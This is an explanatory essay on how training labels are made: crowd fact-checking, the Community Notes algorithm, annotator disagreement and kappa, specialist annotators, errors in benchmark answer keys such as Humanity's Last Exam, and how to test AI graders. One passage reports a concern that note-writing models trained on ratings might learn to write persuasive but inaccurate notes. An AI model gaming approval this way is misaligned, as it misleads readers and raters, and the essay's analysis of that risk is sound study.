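*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of pooled lay judgment on real news. It used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles, while 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk each rated 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence.

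The researchers then formed groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and averaged each group's ratings. With about ten people in a group, the average correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other, even though the group members had each spent very little time on an article that the fact-checkers had investigated.

The professionals weren't a very demanding standard, though, because their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.62 with one another. The comparison also slightly favors the lay groups, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's, and so easier to match. Since the researchers treated the professionals as the standard, the study can't reveal mistakes that both groups made.

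The material being judged matters as well. A headline about a politician or a miracle cure gives ordinary readers clues, such as a sensational tone or a conflict with what they already know, but a choice between 10 and 40 milligrams does not. Each reader of the headlines probably had a slight tendency to be right, and averaging amplified that tendency, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

Results on breaking news were less encouraging. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) asked ordinary Americans to judge articles soon after publication and concluded that crowds had only a limited ability to identify false news. Readers have less to compare a story with before fact-checkers and other outlets have covered it.

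### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Balancing a group by party, as Allen and colleagues did, requires knowing each member's politics. Community Notes, the system that Meta borrowed from X (formerly Twitter), instead infers people's viewpoints from how they rate notes. Volunteers write these short notes on misleading posts, usually with a link to a source, and others rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

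Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the algorithm in *Birdwatch*, named after an early version of the system. It predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term is the match between the rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's, f_n. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software fits all these numbers to the ratings. Nobody defines the viewpoints in advance, but in American data they correspond roughly to left and right.

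X shows a note to everyone if the note's own term, i_n, is high enough (the threshold was 0.40 in the published version). Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If everyone on one side rates a partisan note 1 and everyone on the other side rates it 0, the ratings fit perfectly with an i_n of 0.2 and an f_n of 0.5. This i_n is below the threshold, so X doesn't show the note. If a second note averages 0.8 on each side, its i_n is 0.5 and its f_n is 0, so X shows it.

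If 100 of the partisan note's supporters rate it and only ten opponents do, its average rating is 0.91, and a majority vote would publish it. Its own term is still 0.2, because the viewpoint match accounts for the supporters' high ratings. The real software also penalizes large values, more heavily for the note's own term than for the viewpoint terms, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

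This fits Barnett's account of when agreement counts as evidence. An observer could have predicted that people on one side would like the note, so their agreement adds little. Agreement between people who usually disagree is better evidence because it is harder to predict.

But the algorithm corrects only for disagreements that show up in the ratings. People on the left and right are equally unlikely to know the starting dose of lisinopril, and may equally prefer a confidently worded note with the wrong figure. Their shared error would raise i_n just as a shared correct judgment would. Contributors rate whether a note is helpful, and they can find it helpful for its clarity or tone without having checked whether it is true.

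The requirement for agreement also keeps most notes hidden. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analyzed about 1.76 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90% had never reached the public. Some had too few ratings, and others were probably bad. But on the most divisive subjects, an accurate note may stay hidden only because one side won't rate it helpful. This would matter less for training labels, since a developer could leave those claims unlabeled, but the model would then learn less about the most disputed claims than about others.

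Community Notes does not entirely replace professional fact-checkers either. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that notes cited fact-checking sources up to five times as often as earlier research had suggested. Notes about posts that belonged to a broader false narrative were especially likely to cite them. In Coady's terms, the contributors act partly as judges of experts. When a note links to a fact-check, raters have to decide whether to trust the organization that wrote it. If there were fewer fact-checks, contributors would have less to cite.

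In July 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI models that propose notes alongside human writers, while people continued to do the rating. In February 2026, it started testing notes that an AI drafts at a contributor's request and then revises using people's ratings and suggestions.

AI can write notes on far more posts than volunteers can, but it doesn't add raters. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training the models on the ratings their notes receive, which is RLHF with a more demanding test of approval. They acknowledged that models might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, and that too many notes could overwhelm the raters. A note that must appeal to both sides is harder to slant politically, but this requirement reduces factual errors only if enough raters read the linked source.

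## What disagreement among annotators means

Majority votes and weighted averages turn several annotators' labels into one answer. Developers also look at how often the labels differed, usually to judge quality, and suspect careless work or unclear instructions when annotators often disagree. Over the past decade or so, many researchers have argued that treating disagreement this way wastes information, because people also disagree for reasons unrelated to carelessness.

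### Agreement corrected for chance

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims. They both call the same 70 "true" and the same 10 "false", so they agree on 80% of the claims. They disagree on the other 20, and each calls 10 of those "true".

But each annotator said "true" 80 times. As in the earlier example of two fact-checkers, people who split their labels 80–20 would agree on 68% of claims by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore much lower than the raw agreement:

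κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

If the annotators had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60, so comparing kappa scores from datasets with different mixes of claims is risky.

Low agreement limits how accurate the annotators can be. If every claim is either true or false, one of the two annotators is wrong about each of the 20 claims they split on. That is at least 20 errors in 200 labels, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because they could both be wrong about any of the 80 claims they agreed on. Even two annotators with a kappa of 1 may be making the same mistakes.

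Measured agreement also depends on the formula used. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 claims that fact-checking organizations had already investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions, answered them from web sources, and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence (which included cherry-picking). A second group repeated this work for 100 of the claims. The paper reports a kappa of 0.619, using a version that assumes a guesser would pick each verdict equally often. Fleiss' kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often annotators used each verdict, was only 0.503 for the same labels, because more than half the claims were labeled "refuted". The first figure implies that the annotators gave the same verdict about 71% of the time.

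Even that probably overstates how much annotators agree. Before the 100 claims were chosen, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had discarded any claim whose verdict annotators still disputed after two rounds.

### Disagreement as information

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the assumption that every example has one correct label. They had crowdworkers read sentences about medicine and choose the relation, such as "treats" or "causes", that each expressed between two highlighted terms. For a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". Workers disagreed about another, which said that when antibiotics were scarce during World War II, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. This sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't clearly say so, which makes it a poor example for teaching a computer how English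 expresses treatment, and a single label would hide that.

Aroyo and Welty kept a count of how many workers chose each relation. In their experiments, the pattern of answers settled once 15 to 20 people had labeled a sentence. They also warned that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One project told annotators to treat locations as permanent, so they had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from it.

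Disagreement among annotators might be mostly random error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* with 500 pairs of short sentences. Given the first sentence in each pair, 50 people rated the second on a sliding scale from certainly false to certainly true. Removing unreliable raters and unusable answers left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

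If annotators all aim at the same answer and miss it at random, their ratings should form one hump around that answer, with a wider hump for harder pairs. If a pair has two common interpretations, its ratings should form two humps. For each pair, the researchers set ten ratings aside, fitted both one hump and several to the rest, and checked which fit predicted the ten better. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second hump, and most of the rest showed a consensus. In one of the divided pairs, annotators disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully.

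In a smaller experiment, annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when they saw only a pair of words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could explain part of the increase.

The usual name for this kind of difference, "human label variation", comes from Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different answers can't all be right. She distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention. She accepts that assuming a single correct answer makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as the capital of Italy, but thinks it often doesn't for questions such as whether a comment is toxic.

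RLHF has made the issue more pressing. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites a 2025 analysis by Zhang and others of two public datasets in which annotators compared AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and Zhang and others attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. One annotator may care more about accuracy, for example, and another about brevity or warmth. Xu and colleagues want developers to preserve this variation for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself) because it reflects the variety of human values.

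Two studies support the idea that much of the variation among annotators is systematic. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators differ in how often they use each label and in whom they tend to agree with. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), item difficulty alone could not explain the disagreement. Annotators also had lasting tendencies of their own, and certain pairs regularly agreed with each other.

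But a systematic difference can also be a systematic mistake. Two annotators who learned pharmacology from the same outdated textbook would consistently agree on the same wrong answers. Their mistakes would not count as errors in the sense used by Plank or by Xu and colleagues, whose examples are slips, misunderstood instructions and faulty software. Someone who sincerely believes that adults start lisinopril at 40 milligrams can read the question carefully, give their best judgment and still be wrong. Dividing labels into careless errors and legitimate variation leaves no obvious place for honest false beliefs, which are the main risk when annotators don't know the subject.

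### Whether a split means there is no fact

Aroyo and Welty drew the much larger conclusion from their results that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. In a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) write that the usual idea of "ground truth" rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats human disagreement as technical noise.

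What disagreement among annotators means depends on what a label is supposed to record. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used a definition in which one sentence follows from another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Under that definition, a label should record how people react. If readers fall into two large groups, there is no single typical reaction, and a single label would misreport their judgments.

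The correct starting dose of lisinopril, by contrast, depends on how the drug affects patients and on what the prescribing information recommends, not on what annotators think. In the earlier example, six of ten annotators chose 40 milligrams, but the right answer was 10. Ratings from a larger crowd might well form two stable peaks, one at each dose. This would show that both beliefs are common, which is useful to know, but it wouldn't make both true.

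Aroyo and Welty's own results depend on this distinction. One of their sentences said that a physician had identified the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease, hemophilic arthropathy. Medical experts marked "causes" because they knew hemophilia causes the disease. The crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. Their label fit the sentence better, but the experts were right about hemophilia and would have been even if every crowdworker had disagreed. The article also reports that the crowd's labels were 81% accurate overall and the experts' 79%, figures that can't be calculated without treating some labels as correct.

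Plank's more moderate view is easier to defend, though high agreement isn't quite the right test of whether a question has one answer. People asked to name the capital of Australia would probably disagree, since many believe it is Sydney, but the only correct answer is Canberra.

When annotators who know a subject have read the same evidence carefully and still disagree, their disagreement may mean that the question is too vague to have one answer, or that it has a definite answer nobody has discovered. For example, whether a new drug prevents strokes is a factual question even while the trials are unfinished.

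### One standard or each annotator's own view

Developers can influence how much annotators disagree through the instructions they write. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive instructions. Descriptive instructions invite annotators to give their own views, as in a survey, which is what a researcher studying what people find hateful needs. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, which ask annotators to apply one standard, set out in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it.

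To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

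Asking about "criteria" made no difference by itself. Without detailed guidelines, people apparently relied on their own views. In the first row, annotators agreed on almost three-quarters of their labels but were only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is why the correction for chance matters.

The high score in the middle row means people could follow the guidelines consistently. It doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech well, although readers can dispute the definition. According to Röttger and colleagues, the worst choice is not to specify whether annotators should give their own views or apply one standard, because the labels then do neither properly. The instructions from 2022 sometimes came close to this. Anthropic mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" for themselves, which is descriptive, but then used their choices to train a single reward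 model as if they had all applied the same standard.

Neither approach suits factual claims well. Asking annotators "Do you personally feel that 10 milligrams is the right dose?" would show what they believe about lisinopril. Writing "the right dose is 10 milligrams" into the guidelines would produce nearly perfect agreement, but every label would then reflect the judgment of whoever wrote the guidelines, and agreement would be just as high if that person had written 40.

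A shared standard is more useful for questions that evidence can't settle than for factual ones. Examples include how far a rounded number may be from the exact one, and whether a figure that was correct last year counts as false. Annotators who disagree about these questions will label claims differently even when they know the same facts. Guidelines can settle such disagreements, but someone still has to check the facts, such as the correct dose of a drug.

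### Five reasons for a split

Researchers who re-examine disputed factual labels tend to find a mixture of causes. *VERISCORE* (2024) examined nine claims on which annotators did not fully agree. Some annotators had made plain mistakes, such as misreading a name. Others had interpreted the claim differently, struggled with a long and complicated one, or missed indirect supporting evidence. For training data, it helps to separate five causes because they call for different responses: vague wording, insufficient evidence, unequal knowledge, a value judgment inside the claim, and inattention.

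"India is larger than China" is vague. It is true of population and false of land area, so two well-informed annotators can give opposite labels. Recording a 50–50 split would wrongly suggest that the facts are in doubt. It is better to rewrite the claim as "India has more people than China" and label that. Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025) propose this for fact-checking in *Dis2Dis*. A system would edit the claim to spell out an interpretation that the evidence clearly supports, instead of predicting a verdict that people dispute.

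Someone first has to notice the vagueness, and some evidence suggests that trained people can. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked sentences in summaries as ambiguous or not, and agreement in the final dataset was about 0.73 (kappa). That was after two experts had reviewed every case and made the final decision, so ordinary annotators working alone would probably agree less.

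Annotators who understand a claim in the same way can still disagree when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a claim states that half of a population group had been vaccinated by February 1, and the only source gives a figure of 33% for January 31. One annotator may answer "refuted", because such a jump in one day is very unlikely, while a stricter one answers "not enough evidence". Schlichtkrull and colleagues looked for such cases by asking a new annotator to reach a verdict using only the questions and answers from each investigation. If that verdict differed from the first, other annotators searched again. About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed this second round.

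The right response is therefore to look for more evidence. If there is none, a developer has good reason to keep the spread of labels, because the share of careful readers who find the evidence convincing is some indication of how strong it is. But the developer should record that the spread describes readers' judgments of the evidence. Readers can be convinced by weak evidence, so a claim that 70% of them label "supported" isn't necessarily 70% likely to be true.

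When annotators disagree because some know more than others, preserving their disagreement in the training data does harm. A model trained to reproduce the six-to-four split on lisinopril would learn to favor the wrong dose, because most of the annotators didn't know the right one. Neither collecting more votes from the same pool nor rewriting the question will help, since the question is already clear. The developer needs someone who knows the answer, or at least knows which reference to trust.

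Some claims contain a value judgment that is easy to miss. Two pharmacologists may agree on how many patients get a cough from lisinopril and how many have a serious reaction, but disagree about whether "lisinopril is a safe drug" because they differ over how much risk is acceptable. More research on the drug won't settle that. The developer can separate the two questions, giving the factual one an ordinary label and keeping the spread of annotators' answers about acceptable risk. If a model has to give one answer, Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which rule by majority vote but also publish the dissenting opinions. Paid annotators may not resemble the public, so the spread of their value judgments may not represent the public's.

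Inattention is the one cause that fits the traditional view of disagreement as noise. If an annotator misread a name or clicked the wrong button, the resulting disagreement contains no information worth keeping. Asking the annotator to look again, or having someone else label the item again, usually fixes the error.

A single claim can have several of these problems. "Lisinopril works better than older drugs" leaves out which drugs and what counts as better, and most annotators wouldn't know whether it's true however they interpreted it. Someone has to rewrite the claim more clearly before even a pharmacologist can judge it.

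### Finding out which reason applies

Labels alone rarely show why annotators disagreed. A six-to-four split could come from a vague question or from a clear one that most annotators got wrong. Developers can learn more by asking annotators how sure they are.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, did this with 560 claims from AI-generated answers to questions about the news. Four freelancers and one of the researchers checked the claims against news articles, with about ten articles for each question. Beside every label was a column for marking it as uncertain, and the instructions promised that nobody would be penalized for using it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score, which works for any number of annotators:

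| Claims | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All claims | 0.49 |
| No annotator reported uncertainty (56% of claims) | 0.68 |
| At least one annotator reported uncertainty | 0.38 |

Metropolitansky and Larson point to a similar gap in AmbiFC, an earlier dataset, where alpha was 0.55 for claims labeled with high certainty and 0.21 for the others. Some of the difference could come from the mix of labels in each group, which affects both alpha and kappa. Still, asking annotators whether they are sure takes very little effort and seems to help developers find the claims that need another look.

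Disagreement alone doesn't show why annotators disagreed. When the researchers reviewed the disputed claims, they attributed some splits to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. The majority's label became the final, or gold, label for 81% of all claims. For the other 19%, the gold label was one researcher's own, because the claim needed articles that the freelancers didn't have, there was no majority, or the researchers concluded that the annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed something.

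The *VeriTrail* instructions also almost entirely ruled out disagreement caused by differences in what annotators knew, because annotators could not use any outside knowledge. If the articles didn't mention the capital of the United States, annotators had to mark "The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." as lacking evidence. The labels therefore record whether the articles support a claim, not whether it is true. A developer who wants labels for truth can't remove differences in knowledge this way, and a column for uncertainty or a skip button won't identify annotators who are confident but wrong.

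Asking annotators for reasons gives a better chance of catching errors. *EVADE* (2025) describes how an earlier dataset, VariErr, separated errors from real variation in judgments about pairs of sentences. Annotators explained their labels, then judged in a second round whether the explanations supported the labels. A label that came from a misclick or a misreading is unlikely to pass this check.

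An annotator who sincerely holds a false belief could easily meet a requirement to explain their choices. "I chose the second answer because adults start on 40 milligrams" explains the choice well, even though the dose is wrong. But it puts the mistaken belief in writing, where a pharmacist could spot it in seconds.

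## Specialists and AI graders as judges

Some annotators don't know the usual starting dose of lisinopril, and the obvious remedy is to hire pharmacists, who would. AI companies have moved toward using specialists since 2025. In September of that year, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 annotators and planned to increase its number of specialist annotators tenfold. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help teach its AI to build financial models. The change is far from complete, since Google's contractors were still rating medical answers without special expertise in September 2025.

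### What a web search can't replace

GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't easily answer with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that specialists with doctorates got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% even with access to the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the non-specialists were only about an eighth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the specialists were slightly over halfway.

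Telling annotators to look things up would therefore help little with questions like these. The gap is probably much smaller for routine questions, because their answers, such as a standard starting dose, are easy to find.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives these figures for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, but the figures probably describe a wider set. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question qualified for Diamond only if the specialists who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-specialists did. A majority vote of the three non-specialists would therefore have missed every question in the subset. The selection rule guarantees that result, but it also means there were at least 198 questions on which pooling three non-specialists' answers did not help.

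The specialists' 65% measures how often one specialist reached the answer that another had written, so in about a third of cases at least one of them was wrong. A developer who hires a single specialist per question would collect many wrong labels on questions this hard.

Current models score far higher than either group did. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond, or about seven mistakes in 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because the leading scores are close to the maximum.

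### When specialists write the answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 hard academic questions with short answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and the answer key. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

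Contributors first tried each question on several leading AI models. Questions that called for a short written answer advanced only if every model got them wrong. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field. The reviewers judged whether a question was precise and suitable, but they didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

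In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human specialists and its own software to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to published research.

One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine can be used after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key said one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and concluded that an ampoule's contents should be used immediately. FutureHouse suspected that the mistake came from an easily misread slide on a pharmacy regulator's website. If so, a specialist contributor made the same kind of error as an annotator who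 trusts a quotation from the wrong section of a hospital's page.

The benchmark's creators then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several reviewers per question. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one reviewer's dissent had been enough to count against an answer. The creators argued that a lone reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that proves an answer right, and that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily check.

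Part of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from what each group counted. Published papers often contradict each other, so an answer that conflicts with one of them may still be correct. But a process that lets the question's author respond to objections also tends to favor the author, especially when the evidence is obscure. Even by the lower figure, specialists disputed nearly one answer in five.

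After students from top American universities worked through a sample of 200 questions, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. If every disagreement reflects a wrong answer in the key, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks, and the benchmark's creators announced a version they would update regularly. Alibaba researchers attempted a much broader correction in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They had outside specialists examine all 2,500 questions and had several AI models attempt each one eight times. The researchers' own experts made the final decisions. When a question needed repair, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections.

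They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so the numbers don't mean most answers were wrong. The uncertain group includes questions that needed expertise the team didn't have, questions on which experts still disagreed, and many from subjects where correctness is hard to establish.

On questions whose wording or answer had been corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained roughly 30 to 40 points. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy much more closely, so some of their apparent overconfidence on the original test was confidence in correct answers that the answer key marked wrong.

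These gains may overstate how bad the original key was. Reviewers looked at questions partly because the models' answers differed from the key, so the revised group was bound to include many questions on which models had been marked wrong. If the reviewers also leaned toward the models' answers when unsure, the new key would favor the models.

Some corrections depend on interpretation too. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects its words. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because computers can introduce small numerical differences between the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer thinking about real hardware could still defend the original answer, so the question needed clearer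 wording as much as a corrected answer.

### Why hard questions collect mistakes

If a dataset accepts only questions that every model fails, it lets in hard questions but also questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

Suppose that HLE's 70,000 attempts were all separate questions, that contributors had the wrong answer to 5% of them, and that no model happened to give the same wrong answers. All 3,500 faulty questions would pass the test. If 13,000 questions passed in total, 27% of them would have wrong answers. The 5% is only illustrative, but the example shows how careful specialists could produce an answer key with as many errors as FutureHouse reported.

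The problem gets worse as models improve. If newer models failed only 1% of the 66,500 questions with correct keys, 665 of those would be kept along with the 3,500 faulty ones. About 84% of the kept questions would then have wrong keys.

Prizes for questions the models got wrong may have made this worse by encouraging trick questions. One HLE question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and its listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that some chemists don't consider it noble.

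Developers can use the same reasoning to decide where to look for errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a benchmark whose contributors had to write a full solution to each of their questions, and in several cases they found a mistake by doing so. Many also revised a question, and sometimes its answer, after seeing the models' replies. After the models were tested on the finished benchmark, the original authors reviewed every question that no model had solved. This review focuses on the questions most likely to have wrong answer keys, although an author whose mistake came from a misunderstanding may repeat it.

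Errors occur even in mathematics, where specialists can often prove that an answer is right. Epoch AI, a research organization, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in the main tiers of its FrontierMath benchmark, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose after the corrections, but their rankings stayed broadly similar. Wrong answers may therefore do little harm when a developer only wants to compare two models, but they do more harm in training, where the model learns them.

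### Criteria from physicians, grades from a model

An answer key works for a question with one short answer, but a patient's message to a chatbot usually needs a longer reply. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write grading criteria for realistic health conversations. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes something harmful. An AI grader, originally GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets and adds up the points. The test has 5,000 conversations, according to Artificial Analysis. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations with clinicians about consultations, writing and research.

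For the lisinopril question, a physician might award eight points for stating that adults usually start on 10 milligrams once a day, and subtract nine for recommending 40. The grader doesn't need to know pharmacology because it only has to check which dose the reply recommends. This divides the work sensibly, but if the physician misremembers the dose, the grader will penalize every correct reply.

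Other criteria require more judgment from the grader, such as whether a reply explains clearly enough when to seek urgent care. OpenAI therefore compared GPT-4.1's decisions with those of physicians on the same replies, and reported that the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, since physicians often disagreed on complex health topics. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cite this disagreement in HealthBench when they defend the disagreement rate in their own benchmark.

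HLE uses its AI grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, for a narrower task. The grader compares a model's final answer with the answer key and is instructed not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. A developer can easily check whether it does this well, but whoever wrote the key still decides which answers count as correct.

### How to test an AI grader

Some developers want a model to replace annotators entirely and judge the content for itself. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that the usual agreement scores can't justify this. They can show that a model matches people but not that it is a better choice, and there is no accepted score at which a model is good enough. Their own test needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 examples:

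1. Set one annotator aside, and measure how closely that person's labels and the model's labels match those of the remaining annotators.
2. Estimate how often the model does at least as well as the person.
3. Repeat this for each annotator, using a statistical test that lets the model do slightly worse because it is cheaper.
4. Accept the model as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

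The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and others that are now old, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

This test works well if the label is supposed to reflect typical human judgment or if the annotators are good, but not if they don't know the subject. If three laypeople all choose 40 milligrams and the model chooses 10, the model loses to each of them even if 10 is correct, because the other two always agree with the person set aside. Calderon and colleagues also offer versions that compare a model with a single expert or give better annotators more weight, but then the developer has to know who the better annotators are.

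Agreement becomes especially misleading when a model may be more accurate than the people it is supposed to match. Suppose people are right about 80% of a set of true-or-false claims. Three AI graders would compare with them as follows:

| AI grader | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 68% |
| Makes exactly the same errors as people | 80% | 100% |

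A developer who picked the grader with the highest agreement would choose the one that copies people's mistakes over the one that makes none.

A better test is to re-examine the disagreements, as Google DeepMind did in a 2024 study of the factual accuracy of long answers. The study's grader, SAFE, used a language model and Google searches to check each fact separately. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers' earlier labels on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and concluded that SAFE was right in 76 cases and the crowdworkers in 19. If that sample was typical, crowdworkers' mistakes explain about 21 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement.

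This is a much better reason to trust SAFE than the 72% is. But it can't reveal facts that SAFE and the crowdworkers both got wrong, and it needs a referee more reliable than either. For many of the facts in that study, a researcher with enough time and a search engine may have been reliable enough. On harder subjects the referee would have to be a specialist, and the GPQA scores suggest that a current model may be more accurate than the specialist.

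Suppose a specialist is right about 80% of difficult true-or-false claims and a model about 95%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 23% of the claims, and the model will be right in roughly five out of six of those disagreements. A developer who always sides with the specialist would therefore replace a correct label with a wrong one in most of them. Always siding with the model would be more accurate, but nobody would catch its remaining errors, and the developer couldn't tell if a later version got worse.

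The developer can partly escape this circle by having the specialist check the model's evidence instead of comparing two verdicts. A pharmacist who would never have noticed the mistake about ampoules can confirm it once a model points to the right paragraph of the standard. Recognizing a good argument is often easier than finding one. But the experiments on persuasive wrong answers show that people can be fooled, and a specialist under time pressure probably can be too.

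Developers can also test a grader by planting errors. They could take an answer that gives the correct dose, change 10 milligrams to 40, and see whether the grader marks the answer wrong. This requires a few answers known to be right, but nobody has to know more than the grader overall. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good result would show only that the grader catches the kinds of mistakes the developers thought of.

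### Choosing specialists by their results

Developers who still need human judges have to decide which ones to trust. Goldman treated credentials as only one kind of evidence, and thought a track record might be the best kind a novice can get. Developers can keep much better records than most novices because they can give hundreds of specialists the same questions.

Short track records are unreliable, however. Suppose a developer tests 20 specialists on ten true-or-false questions, and each specialist has a 60% chance of getting any question right. The chance that at least one will score nine or ten through luck is about 61%. With 100 questions, it is very unlikely that any would get at least 90% right.

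Early luck can do lasting damage if other people act on it. In *Track Records*, a paper on how communities identify experts, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates their estimate, some more accurately than others. After every toss, the simulation scores everyone's prediction, and all the scientists can see the full record. In one version, they use these records only to decide who is reliable. In the other, they also move their own estimates toward those of the scientists with the best records.

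Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists' estimates were less accurate in the second version, even though weaker scientists could learn from stronger ones. The most trusted scientists were also less likely to be the most accurate. A few scientists had good records early on by chance, and the others adopted their opinions. Once everyone held similar views, their predictions were also similar, so they were hard to tell apart even with a long record.

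Accuracy improved considerably when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anybody's record, and improved less when half of them chose whom to listen to at random. Huang doubts that either solution is practical in science, where results can be expensive and scientists face pressure to take prominent colleagues seriously. A simulation of coin tosses can't show how common the problem is. Huang also discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult and do find the reliable people.

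An AI developer has more control than a scientific community does. It can have specialists answer separately and keep their scores private, as in the version of the simulation where records worked well. But it could also easily make the mistake of letting the first few high scorers write the guidelines and gold labels. Later specialists would then earn good scores by agreeing with them, and the records would improve every month without being evidence that anyone is right.

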